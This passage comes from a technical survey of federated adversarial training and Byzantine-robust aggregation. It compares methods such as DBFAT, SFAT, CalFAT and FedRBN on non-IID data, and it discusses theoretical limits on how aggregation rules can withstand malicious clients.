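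FedDynAT also adds a penalty called FedCurv, which pulls a client's model towards the other clients' last models, whereas FedProx pulls it towards the last global model. FedCurv pulls hardest on the parameters that matter most to each of the other clients. Clients have to upload each parameter's importance value along with the parameters, which doubles the size of the upload.

On uneven CIFAR-10 data with five clients, FedDynAT reached 66.8% clean and 35.9% robust accuracy in 100 rounds. FedAvg with one local pass per round needed 800 rounds to reach 67.5% and 36.0%. The reduction in computation is smaller than the reduction in rounds, because the first five rounds of a schedule that starts at 50 local passes per round take 250 passes through the data. Most of the loss in robust accuracy from uneven data also remains with FedDynAT, since the same network reached 42% with IID clients.

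Most of the benefit comes from the schedule. After 50 rounds, robust accuracy was 27.8% with neither change, 31.0% with the penalty, 34.8% with the schedule and 35.3% with both. This comparison somewhat overstates FedDynAT's advantage, because Shah and colleagues chose the baseline's number of local passes by its clean accuracy. With a budget of 100 rounds, the baseline reached 35.0%, less than a percentage point behind FedDynAT.

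### Why rare classes suffer most

Zhang and colleagues found that both clean and robust accuracy on one randomly chosen client were lower for its rarer classes. They suggest that adversarial training makes this imbalance worse. A class with few images yields few adversarial examples, and adversarial examples take longer to learn than ordinary ones.

To see how this could happen, suppose a client has 480 photographs of cats and 20 of dogs. Its model gives the correct class a probability of 98.2% on the cats and 81.8% on the dogs. During training, each photograph pushes on the score of its class with a force of one minus that probability. The total force is 480 × 0.018 = 8.6 from the cats and 20 × 0.182 = 3.6 from the dogs.

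If an attack narrows the gap between the right and wrong scores by 2 on every photograph, the probabilities fall to 88.1% for cats and 37.8% for dogs. The model now misclassifies every dog but no cats. The forces rise to 57 for cats and 12 for dogs, so the cats' advantage grows from 2.4:1 to 4.6:1 even though the model gets only the dogs wrong. Examples of the common class soon become easy in ordinary training and lose most of their influence, but their adversarial versions stay difficult and continue to outweigh the rare class.

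Missing classes also limit which attacks a client can prepare for. A client without deer photographs learns to rule out deer, so PGD against its model will tend to make it label a cat as a dog rather than a deer. Other clients' data raise the deer score in the averaged model, so an attacker may easily make that model label the same cat as a deer. Ten classes form 45 pairs, but five clients with two classes each cover only five of them. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this the class information gap in *FedAPT*.

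### Five defences and four federated algorithms

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different defence or a different way of combining the clients' models would help. They paired five forms of adversarial training with FedAvg, FedProx, FedNova and SCAFFOLD, and averaged robust accuracy over four attacks. Their ordinary models, both central and federated, had zero robust accuracy.

Standard PGD training uses adversarial examples alone. ALP and TRADES also penalise a model for responding differently to an image and its altered version. MMA trains on the altered version only if the model classifies the original correctly, and AVMixup trains on blends of the two with softened labels. Each cell gives clean and then robust accuracy in per cent:

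| Defence | FedAvg, IID | FedAvg, non-IID | FedProx, non-IID | FedNova, non-IID | SCAFFOLD, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 58.0 / 32.0 | 46.8 / 26.8 | 48.0 / 27.5 | 47.0 / 26.5 | 42.4 / 27.2 |
| ALP | 62.8 / 31.8 | 56.2 / 28.8 | 55.8 / 29.1 | 55.8 / 29.2 | 48.3 / 26.6 |
| TRADES | 64.9 / 32.9 | 60.9 / 27.1 | 61.1 / 27.9 | 60.3 / 28.8 | 59.5 / 27.8 |
| MMA | 65.1 / 30.3 | 59.7 / 28.6 | 60.2 / 28.1 | 61.0 / 28.5 | 61.5 / 28.1 |
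| AVMixup | 66.1 / 32.3 | 61.2 / 28.6 | 61.5 / 28.3 | 62.0 / 28.1 | 61.9 / 28.8 |

Robust accuracy on non-IID data stayed between 26.5% and 29.2% in all 20 combinations. Replacing FedAvg with methods that correct for ordinary client drift never raised it by even two points, so these corrections recovered little robustness. The defences differed mainly in clean accuracy. With FedAvg and non-IID data, AVMixup scored 14 points higher than PGD training on clean images and slightly higher under attack, so plain PGD training is a poor default.

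### DBFAT: borderline examples and a global guide

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, DBFAT, changes the clients' loss in two ways. It first gives more weight to examples near the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one class to another. The client counts the steps dᵢ that PGD needs before the model misclassifies example i, and sets the weight to

ρᵢ = 1 − dᵢ / Σⱼ dⱼ

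where the sum runs over the batch. If four examples take 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, their weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

It also uses the global model as a guide. For an image x with adversarial version x′, the client minimises

ρ · (loss of the local model on x′) + β · (difference between the local model's prediction on x′ and the global model's prediction on x)

The second term should limit the bias from missing classes, since the global model has learned from clients that have data from those classes. TRADES has a similar term but compares the local model only with itself.

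In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks that needs no tuning. The table again lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. ImageNet-12 is a set of photographs in 12 classes.

| Dataset | PGD training | AVMixup | DBFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 58.8 / 22.1 | 70.3 / 22.3 | 72.2 / 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 15.3 / 8.6 | 48.2 / 19.4 | 52.2 / 21.2 |
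| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 39.3 / 14.4 | 46.6 / 19.5 | 48.3 / 22.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-IID | 26.3 / 10.3 | 36.2 / 13.2 | 38.2 / 14.0 |
| ImageNet-12, non-IID | 37.4 / 18.3 | 59.6 / 21.9 | 61.4 / 22.1 |

DBFAT did best throughout, but its lead over AVMixup under attack ranged from three points to almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, DBFAT still lost 20 points of clean accuracy when the data were non-IID. PGD training fell to 15.3% there, although it had scored 46.8% with FedAvg on non-IID data in the larger grid. The results evidently depend heavily on the split and the training settings.

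It is also unclear why the reweighting matters so much. In a batch of 64 examples that take between one and ten steps, with an average of five, the formula gives nearly equal weights, between 0.97 and 1.00. Yet removing the weights lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.9, more than removing the global guide did. Perhaps the batches were very small, or the code scales the weights differently. Later methods address the imbalance by calibrating for rare labels or by changing how much weight the server gives each client.

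### Larger and pretrained models

The experiments of Zizzo, Shah and Zhang and their colleagues date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly use small networks trained from scratch. Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Lorica*, retested several of these defences on ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They used 15 clients with only mild skew (α = 10) and averaged the scores over the clients' own test data:

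| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with PGD training | 39.3% | 42.5% | 12.5% | 25.3% |
| FedProx with TRADES | 52.9% | 45.4% | 24.6% | 25.3% |
| DBFAT | 53.6% | 44.9% | 25.1% | 25.3% |

DBFAT again beat PGD training comfortably on clean images, but it was no better overall than FedProx with TRADES. Some of the scores are hard to believe. For PGD training on CIFAR-100, an attack designed to raise the loss appears to double the model's accuracy.

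Pretraining did not eliminate the accuracy lost to separate training either. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same network centrally on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, it scored 64.4% on clean images and 59.0% under attack. FedAvg with TRADES scored 50.1% and 43.4%. The tests may differ in detail, but a gap of about 15 points on both measures is large for such mild skew. All the methods got worse as skew increased. Lorica, which lets each client keep its own classifier, reached 60.8% and 57.5%, but each client's model only has to suit that client's mix of classes.

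Zhai and colleagues froze CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, and let clients train only a few extra inputs called prompts. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose as the number of classes per client increased from five to all 1,000. FedAPT, which gives every client a summary of the class names across the federation, was up to 8.8 points more robust than the other methods when clients held few classes, but had no advantage when one client held all the classes.

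This fits the class information gap, but the experiment changed the number of clients and the number of classes per client together. No two clients shared a class, so 200 clients had five classes each, while a single client had all 1,000. Zhai and colleagues also found that removing the summary lowered robust accuracy by only 1.8 points on average over 11 datasets, so most of FedAPT's advantage probably comes from other parts of its design. The attack was also weak, changing each pixel by at most 1/255.

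Adding clients can lower accuracy even when the data is IID. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* reports that when the number of clients rose from five to ten, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.8% to 66.2%, and accuracy under a single-step attack fell from 63.1% to 51.5%. Each client then had half as many images and took half as many steps per round, so 100 rounds may have been too few. The researchers also added random noise to the test images, which can disrupt the precisely calculated changes an attack makes. This may be why some of their models scored higher under PGD than on clean images.

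Language models seem to lose less accuracy. On AdvGLUE, a benchmark of deliberately altered text, *SafeLM* (2026) reports that adversarial training lowered a federated model's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 85.1% and raised its accuracy under attack from 63.7% to 74.2%. However, the ordinary model already got most of the altered texts right, while ordinary image models fail almost completely under PGD. The language model therefore had much less robustness to gain, so its small loss of clean accuracy is weak evidence of how much image models would lose.

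## Adjusting adversarial training to uneven data and computing power

Shah and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples add to client drift, because each client makes them with its own biased copy of the model. Zhu, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) by varying the strength of the attack that clients train against. As they raised the limit on pixel changes from 1/255 to 4/255 on SVHN with five clients, the distance between each client's parameters and the average grew.

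Robust accuracy also peaked partway through training and then declined, and stronger training attacks made the decline worse. On CIFAR-10, final robust accuracy was 6.3 points below its peak when training attacks were limited to 2/255 and 13.1 points below when they were limited to 8/255. Cutting local training from ten passes per round to one raised final robust accuracy only from 32.6% to 33.2%.

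Drift therefore grows as robustness falls, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. Robustness can also peak and then decline in central adversarial training, because a network can memorise the adversarial versions of its training images. The central model in Zhu and colleagues' comparison declined less than the federated one, which suggests that federation worsens the decline.

### More weight for clients with low adversarial loss

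Their remedy, Slack Federated Adversarial Training (SFAT), changes only the server's average:

1. Each client trains adversarially and uploads its parameters together with its average loss on adversarial examples.
2. The server multiplies each loss by the client's share of the data and ranks the results.
3. The clients with the lowest results get (1 + α)/(1 − α) times their usual weight. The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, and how many clients to favour, up to half of them.
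4. The server rescales the weights to add up to one and averages the models.

With five equal clients, one of them favoured, and α = 1/11, the favoured client has 1.2 times the weight of each other client. It gets 1.2/5.2 = 23.1% of the average, and each of the others gets 19.2%. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhu and colleagues used α = 1/6, which makes the shares 25.9% and 18.5%.

The table compares SFAT with ordinary federated adversarial training, both using FedAvg, on data with strong label skew:

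| Dataset | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 58.13% | 32.56% | 29.17% |
| | SFAT | 63.36% | 37.14% | 31.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 34.63% | 15.40% | 12.23% |
| | SFAT | 35.65% | 16.24% | 12.45% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 91.52% | 68.98% | 66.59% |
| | SFAT | 91.26% | 72.04% | 68.89% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain under AutoAttack is only about half the gain under PGD, so the PGD scores overstate the benefit. The improvement is still worthwhile for a method that adds almost no overhead. The method also raised accuracy under PGD from 22.2% to 24.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that Zhu and colleagues divided among 455 clients.

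The reason SFAT works is less clear. Zhu and colleagues designed it to counter heterogeneity, but it helped about as much on CIFAR-10 when the data were IID, raising accuracy under PGD from 37.4% to 42.8% and under AutoAttack from 34.0% to 36.2%. They suggest that adversarial training makes clients overfit in different directions even when their data have the same distribution.

Smaller drift doesn't explain the gain well either, because the distance between models appears to be a poor guide to how robust their average will be. In an experiment with clients of unequal size, FedProx cut the final distance between the clients' models and the average by 42% but raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.4 points. SFAT cut the distance by 6% and raised accuracy by 2.4 points.

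The theory does not settle the matter. Zhu and colleagues prove a convergence bound for centralised training that is 0.945 times the usual one if five equal populations share the data and α is 1/11. But the weights also add up to 0.945 before rescaling, and multiplying any loss by 0.945 shrinks its gradients, and therefore the bound, without improving training. The actual algorithm rescales the weights, so this advantage disappears. For federated training, they accept that their bound could rise or fall.

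### The conflict with minimax fairness

SFAT does roughly the opposite of agnostic federated learning, which gives more weight to clients with high losses. To compare the two principles, Zhu and colleagues reversed their rule and lowered the weight of the client with the lowest adversarial loss:

| Share of the lowest-loss client | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | SVHN, clean | SVHN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
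| 23.1% (SFAT) | 62.3% | 35.8% | 91.3% | 71.7% |
| 20.0% (ordinary) | 57.5% | 32.6% | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| 16.7% (reversed) | 50.5% | 27.9% | 90.0% | 64.4% |
| 13.0% (reversed) | 40.5% | 24.4% | 89.5% | 58.6% |

They conclude that federated adversarial training should not favour clients with high losses. The evidence against their reversed rule is strong, but the rule only roughly imitates agnostic federated learning. It moves a fixed amount of weight away from one client each round, while the agnostic method gradually adjusts all the weights until the highest losses fall.

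The scores are also averages, and minimax training is designed to trade some average accuracy for better accuracy on the worst-off client. A fair test would compare the worst client's accuracy under each rule. Even so, an average loss of 17 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 makes it unlikely that any client gained much.

The conflict may arise because a high loss means something different in adversarial training. In ordinary training, it often means that the model has neglected a client. An adversarial loss can also be high because the client's classes look alike, so small changes easily turn one into another. Giving that client more weight will not make its classes look less alike. When Zhu and colleagues applied their slack rule to ordinary federated training, it lowered clean accuracy, so the two kinds of training seem to need different weights.

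### Who pays for the slack

A rule that favours clients with low losses could disadvantage the others. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, however, the favoured client kept changing, and each of the five clients received the extra weight about equally often. Each client's average weight over the whole run was therefore close to the usual 20%.

SFAT's results for individual clients are fairly reassuring. On SVHN, robust accuracy on held-out images rose for all five clients, and the two that had done worst gained the most, about 1.5 points each. On CIFAR-10, per-client scores are available only for training images. The four clients with the highest scores under ordinary federated adversarial training gained between 0.6 and 2.9 points, and those already ahead gained more. SFAT may therefore widen differences between clients somewhat, even when most of them benefit.

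These experiments had five clients with similar amounts of data, so no client was likely to have the highest loss in every round. But a hospital with an unusually poor scanner might never get the extra weight. SFAT ranks clients by their loss multiplied by their share of the data, so it also favours small clients. A client with 1,000 images and a loss of 2 ranks ahead of one with 5,000 images and a loss of 1, although the larger client's model handles attacks better. A client can also gain weight by reporting a false loss of zero, although with these settings it would get at most 1.4 times its usual weight.

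### CalFAT: correcting for how common each class is

SFAT does not change how clients train locally, so common classes still outweigh rare ones during that training. *CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) corrects this imbalance in the loss.

Their method starts from Bayes' rule. Let πₖ(y) be the share of client k's examples that belong to class y. The probability that an input x on that client belongs to class y is

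Pₖ(y | x) = P(x | y) πₖ(y) / Σ_c P(x | c) πₖ(c)

where the sum runs over all classes c. If each class looks the same on every client, P(x | y) is the same everywhere and only the class shares differ. A network can therefore learn a score f_y(x) that stands for log P(x | y), which all clients have in common. Adding log πₖ(y) to the score turns it into the right prediction for client k:

Pₖ(y | x) = softmax of [ f_y(x) + log πₖ(y) ]

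In CalFAT, clients train on these corrected scores. The finished global model uses f_y(x) alone, which suits a population where all classes are equally common.

Suppose a client has 90 photographs of cats and 10 of dogs. The correction shifts the balance between the two scores by ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of cats, so the network itself no longer has to learn to favour them.

To see why, suppose the network gives both classes equal scores on every photograph. In ordinary training, each photograph pushes up the score of its own class with a force equal to one minus the predicted probability of that class. That force is 0.5 here, so the cats push with a total of 45 and the dogs with 5. With the correction, the model gives every photograph a 90% probability of being a cat. Each cat then pushes with a force of 0.1 and each dog with 0.9, so the two totals cancel at 9 each and only real differences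 between the photographs can move the scores apart.

The correction also helps with missing classes. Training on a client without deer photographs would normally lower the deer score on every image. CalFAT adds a tiny constant to each class share so that the logarithm is defined even for a class with no examples. The predicted probability of a deer is then already almost zero, so training lowers the deer score very little.

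### What CalFAT improves

Chen and colleagues compared CalFAT with six other forms of federated adversarial training. They used five clients with strong label skew (α = 0.1) and one local pass per round. For each measure, the table gives the score of whichever other method did best, followed by CalFAT's:

| Dataset | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.35% / 64.69% | 27.20% / 31.12% | 22.47% / 22.91% |
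| CIFAR-100 | 34.92% / 44.57% | 14.90% / 15.21% | 10.87% / 11.49% |
| SVHN | 58.41% / 84.15% | 36.69% / 41.68% | 31.63% / 32.57% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 34.25% / 49.89% | 19.18% / 19.97% | 11.98% / 12.30% |

CalFAT raises clean accuracy by 10 to 26 points but accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48% of clean accuracy with standard PGD training and 35% with CalFAT. Most of the images that only CalFAT classifies correctly can therefore still be misclassified under a strong attack. With 100 clients, clean accuracy similarly rose from 23.9% to 40.7%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 12.1% to 12.5%.

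Even these small gains in robustness are uncertain. Chen and colleagues report two AutoAttack scores for CalFAT at α = 0.05, 25.7% in one comparison and 20.4% in another, though the clean and PGD scores barely differ between the two comparisons. A gain of less than one point is hard to trust when two reports of the same result differ by about five points.

The evidence that CalFAT corrects class imbalance is much stronger. Chen and colleagues took a well-trained model, let each client train it for one more pass, and tested each client's model on every class. With the strongest competing method, one client's model recognised 97% of ships but none of the images in six other classes. With CalFAT, the same client's model recognised at least 28% of the images in every class. CalFAT had almost no advantage on IID data. This is expected, because the formula then adds the same number to every score,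 which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The remaining weakness may lie in the adversarial examples. CalFAT also uses the corrected scores to generate them, so a client without deer photographs rarely trains against attacks that make a cat look like a deer. The correction stops the client from damaging the deer score, but the client still has no information about deer.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the clients' models become identical as their datasets grow without limit. The proof requires each class to look the same on every client, which is false for phones with different cameras. Adversarial training can also break this assumption, because each client makes its adversarial images with a different local model. Even if two clients' cat photographs come from the same distribution, their adversarial versions may not. The proof also assumes that only one set of parameters is best,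 but a neural network can usually produce the same outputs with many different sets.

### Whether FedProx and SCAFFOLD help

FedProx and SCAFFOLD reduce ordinary client drift, so they might be expected to help adversarial training too. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, they made little difference to robust accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found clearer gains on CIFAR-10, and Chen and colleagues' results point both ways. The table shows the change in percentage points when each method replaced FedAvg in standard adversarial training on non-IID data:

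| Experiment and attack | FedProx, clean | FedProx, robust | SCAFFOLD, clean | SCAFFOLD, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, AutoAttack | +1.8 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +1.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, average of four attacks | +1.2 | +0.7 | −4.4 | +0.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, AutoAttack | +2.6 | −1.2 | +2.6 | −2.2 |

Results differed most for SCAFFOLD, which raised clean accuracy by about three points in two experiments and lowered it by more than four in the third. Zhu and colleagues' setting favoured it, because their five clients made ten local passes per round, which leaves plenty of drift to correct. On CIFAR-100 with 20 clients, SCAFFOLD raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.2% to 15.3%, a much larger gain than SFAT's 0.2 points. But on CelebA, with 455 clients, SCAFFOLD failed to converge.

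The results also depend on the attack used. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, FedProx and SCAFFOLD raised accuracy under PGD for most methods but lowered it under AutoAttack for all but one. AutoAttack is the harder test, so its results should carry more weight. An attack that follows gradients, such as PGD, can fail because the gradients have become less useful to it, even if the model is no harder to fool.

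FedProx is unlikely to do much harm with a small penalty. On SVHN, raising the penalty μ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered accuracy under PGD from 68.4% to 67.2%. SCAFFOLD is worth trying when a few clients, such as hospitals, can take part in every round. Zhu and colleagues got their best AutoAttack score on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, 33.3%, by combining SCAFFOLD with SFAT.

### Passing robustness to clients with slow devices

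All these methods require every client to have enough computing power for adversarial training. In *Federated Robustness Propagation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021) let clients with fast devices do this training and pass some of the resulting robustness to the rest.

The FedRBN method relies on batch normalisation, a step that many networks apply between layers. This step subtracts a mean μ from each internal signal and divides by a standard deviation σ, so that the next layer receives values on a consistent scale. The signals differ between clean and adversarial images, and also between photographs from different cameras. Each client therefore keeps its own means and variances, and clients that train adversarially keep two sets, one for clean images and one for adversarial ones.

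A client with a slow device can measure only the clean set. The server estimates the other set for it in three steps:

1. It compares the slow client's clean statistics with those of every client that trains adversarially, using cosine similarity.
2. It converts the similarities into weights that strongly favour the closest matches.
3. It averages the adversarial means and variances with these weights and sends the result to the slow client.

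Suppose two fast clients have similarities of 0.99 and 0.96. The server divides each similarity by 0.01 before applying softmax, so the first client gets about 20 times the weight of the second (95% against 5%).

The slow client then trains on clean images only, but passes each batch through the network twice, once with each set of statistics. It minimises the average of the two losses and leaves the borrowed statistics unchanged. This takes twice as much computation as ordinary training, but still far less than adversarial training.

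Hong and colleagues tested FedRBN on five collections of digit images with very different styles, divided among 50 clients. Robust accuracy under PGD was 62.0% when every client trained adversarially and 55.8% when only 20% did. The 20% setting used about 40% of the computation and had slightly higher clean accuracy (87.3% against 84.9%). Scores were lower under AutoAttack, but FedRBN still outperformed FedAvg with adversarial training (48.3% against 32.9%).

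The borrowed statistics account for much of the gain. With 20% of clients training adversarially, robust accuracy was 41.9% when the slow clients used their own clean statistics, 51.0% when they used the borrowed ones, and 55.8% when they also used them in training. For about the same total computation, FedRBN reached 56.1% robust and 86.2% clean accuracy, while FedAvg with a less computationally demanding kind of adversarial training on every client reached 47.1% and 63.6%.

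Robustness transfers less easily between clients whose images differ more. On DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and other image styles, robust accuracy was 35.7% when all 30 clients trained adversarially and 28.1% when 20% did. Without the extra training, the borrowed statistics did slightly worse than the clean ones. Hong and colleagues attribute this to image styles differing more from each other than clean images differ from altered ones.

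FedRBN deals with feature shift, and there is less reason to expect it to work under label skew. A client with mostly cats has different internal statistics from a client with mostly lorries, even if both use the same camera, so the server may treat a difference in classes as a difference in appearance. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, where the clients differed in classes, FedRBN had the second-lowest AutoAttack score of the seven methods. Sharing the statistics may also reveal information about a client's data. Hong and colleagues suggest adding noise to the statistics, which would presumably make the estimates less accurate.

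### Sharing examples between clients

A client can also learn about classes it lacks if it receives examples of them. In *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use adversarial examples made from public data. The server trains an initial model on a labelled public dataset and gives each client part of that dataset. Each client makes adversarial examples from its part, exchanges them with the other clients, and trains on the whole collection together with its private data. This exposes it to attacks made with other clients' models, while its private images stay on the device.

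In one test, clients with four styles of digit trained together, and a fifth client made the attacks with its own model. Accuracy rose in all five versions of the test, for instance from 61.8% to 85.8% when the attacker had synthetic digits. But Luo and colleagues considered only transfer attacks because an attacker does not normally know the model's parameters, whereas in federated learning every participant receives them.

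A December 2025 study, *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, uses the simpler remedy that Zhao and colleagues proposed for ordinary training, a common set of clean images. The researchers set aside 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 per class, and divided the other 40,000 among five clients with two classes each. Every client received a random part of the common set and made its own adversarial examples from the combined data. After 50 rounds, accuracy was as follows:

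| Common images given to each client | Clean | Single-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7% | 24.5% |
| 1,000 | 62.4% | 50.9% |
| 4,000 | 70.1% | 54.8% |
| 9,000 | 73.3% | 56.6% |
| 10,000 | 73.8% | 56.2% |

The first 1,000 shared images, about a ninth of what each client then held, provided most of the benefit. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that ordinary federated training recovers quickly once clients have a few images from other classes. It also suggests that a developer needs only a small shared set.

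However, the size of the gain is doubtful. In another of the study's experiments, ten clients with two classes each and no common images reached 57.8% clean accuracy after 100 rounds, so the 26.7% in the table may be partly due to stopping training too early. The researchers also did not train a model on the common set alone, so it is unclear how much the clients' own data contributed.

The data-sharing researchers report that their method beats CalFAT, with 68.5% clean accuracy against 64.7%, and 54.7% accuracy against 35.0% under a single-step attack. The comparison is unfair to CalFAT because its scores match those Chen and colleagues published for a small network, while the data-sharing model was a much larger ResNet-18. With a ResNet-18, Chen and colleagues reported 76.7% clean accuracy for CalFAT and 47.9% under 20-step PGD, a stronger attack. The noise the data-sharing researchers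 added to their test images may also have raised their robust scores, and they did not use AutoAttack. CalFAT needs no common images, so it is the better first choice when clients differ mainly in their classes.

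## How differences between honest clients hide malicious ones

Most of these methods assume that every client follows the protocol, but a single false update can ruin a plain average. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. This works well when honest clients send similar updates, but when their data differ, their updates do too, and the server struggles to tell a client with rare data from a malicious one.

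### Rules that discount unusual updates

Four rules come up most often:

- The median takes the middle value of each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, drops the m largest and the m smallest, and averages the rest. The server sets m to the number of malicious clients it wants to withstand.
- Krum compares whole updates. For each of the n updates, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, where f is the number of malicious clients. It keeps only the update with the lowest total.
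- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

Suppose five honest clients send 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 for some parameter, and a malicious client sends 1,000. The mean jumps from 4 to 170. The median and Krum both give 4, and a trimmed mean with m = 1 gives 4.25.

Suppose the honest updates are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and nobody attacks. Their mean is 4, but their median is 0, so the median ignores two of the five honest clients. Krum also gives 0 when set to tolerate one malicious client. The trimmed mean gives 3.3 with m = 1 and 0 with m = 2.

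An attacker can shift the median here by sending only values that honest clients also sent. If two malicious clients join and both send 10, the median jumps from 0 to 10.

### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured both problems on MNIST. ("Byzantine" clients are those that may send anything, through malice or malfunction.) In one experiment, all 20 clients were honest, but each digit was rarer than the one before. In another, the digits were equally common, but five of the 25 clients were malicious and copied the same honest client, so that client counted six times.

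The table gives test accuracy. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average, moves any update that is too far from that guess closer to it, and then averages the updates, so it never discards a client completely.

| Rule | No attack, IID | No attack, non-IID | Copying attack, IID | Copying attack, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
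| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, even the scores of 80% to 90% correspond to a model that has learned only the two or three most common digits, so the test images must have been as unbalanced as the training images. Copying an update does little damage when clients have similar data, because the copy is much like the other updates. With non-IID data, plain averaging withstood this attack better than any of the defences, though it would fail against a client that sends 1,000.

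Moderate skew may do much less harm. In *FedRAD*, Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) also trained on MNIST without attackers. The median's error rate was 5.3% with IID data and 6.4% at α = 0.5, but 81% at α = 0.1, where plain averaging's was only 9%. When ten clients trained on false labels at α = 0.1, the error rate was 90% with the median and 38% with plain averaging. The results for averaging varied widely between runs, but with clients this skewed, the median could clearly do worse than no defence.

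### Why no rule can remove the error

Better rules can reduce this damage, but Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some of it is unavoidable. Let δ be the share of malicious clients, μ the minimum curvature of the loss, and ζ² a limit on the honest clients' gradient dissimilarity, here the average squared distance of their gradients from the mean gradient. For any algorithm, there are strongly convex losses on which its error is at least on the order of

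δζ²/μ

The server should ignore an unusual update if it is an attack, but use it if it comes from a client with rare data. The server lacks the information to tell which is the case, so more rounds or more computation do not help.

Suppose a server has five clients and knows that two are malicious. Each client reports a loss of (w − a)²/2, with a = 0 for three of them and a = 10 for the other two. If the two clients at 10 are malicious, the best model for the honest clients is w = 0. If two of the clients at 0 are malicious, the honest clients are at 0, 10 and 10, and their best model is w = 6.67. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any w it chooses will be at least 3.33 from the best model in one case, which means an excess loss of at least 5.6.

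With only one malicious client and reports of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the correct answer could be 0 or 2.5, and the unavoidable excess loss falls to 0.8. If the clients' minima are 1 apart instead of 10, this loss falls by another factor of 100. It therefore grows with both the malicious share and the disagreement between honest clients.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, refined the limit by letting the honest clients' losses differ in curvature too. Suppose three of the five clients have almost flat losses (curvature 0.1) with minima at 0, and the other two have sharply curved losses (curvature 1), one with its minimum at 0 and one at 10. If the sharp client at 0 is malicious, the honest clients' best model is 7.7, because the flat losses have little effect compared with the sharp loss at 10. The best model was 2.5 when all the curvatures were equal,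 so one malicious client now creates three times as much uncertainty.

Allouah and colleagues allow the disagreement between honest gradients to grow with the average gradient:

average of ‖∇Fₖ − ∇f‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇f‖²

(This B² is one less than in the version given earlier, because it measures distances from the mean gradient.) With f malicious clients out of n, they proved that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if

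f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and that the error is then at least

(1/8μ) · G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

In the five-client examples with equal curvatures, B is zero and this formula gives exactly the 5.6 and 0.8 found above. With B² = 2, a server can tolerate fewer than 25% malicious clients, instead of fewer than 50%. The error also rises steeply near this limit. With 100 clients, the last factor is 0.17 for 10 malicious clients, 1 for 20 and 6 for 24.

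These worst-case results mean that some federation with this much disagreement defeats every rule, not that every such federation does. Allouah and colleagues found a similar failure in practice when they trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding a single class. All four robust rules they tried failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. They see this as confirmation of the lower limit. But they also point out that known rules do not reach the best possible limit, so the failure could partly reflect weaknesses in those four rules.

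The lower bound on the error falls to zero if a single model can fit every honest client perfectly, because all honest gradients are then zero at that model and so is G. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a server can reach the optimum in this case, because honest updates become more alike as training proceeds and malicious ones stand out. They argue that large neural networks usually meet this condition. Their proof also requires B² < 1/(60cδ), where c depends on the aggregation rule. If c is 1 and 10% of clients are malicious, B² has to be below 0.17, which allows little heterogeneity. Also, no model can fit every honest client perfectly if those clients give different labels to identical inputs.

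### Mixing updates before filtering

A server can make honest updates more alike by averaging some of them before applying a robust rule. In Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing method, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups and passes only the group averages to the rule.

Dividing the earlier honest updates 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 at random into two pairs and a single update puts both tens in the same pair one time in five. The three group averages are then 0, 0 and 10, and their median is still 0. In all other cases, the median is 5. Over many rounds, the medians average 4, the same as the true mean.

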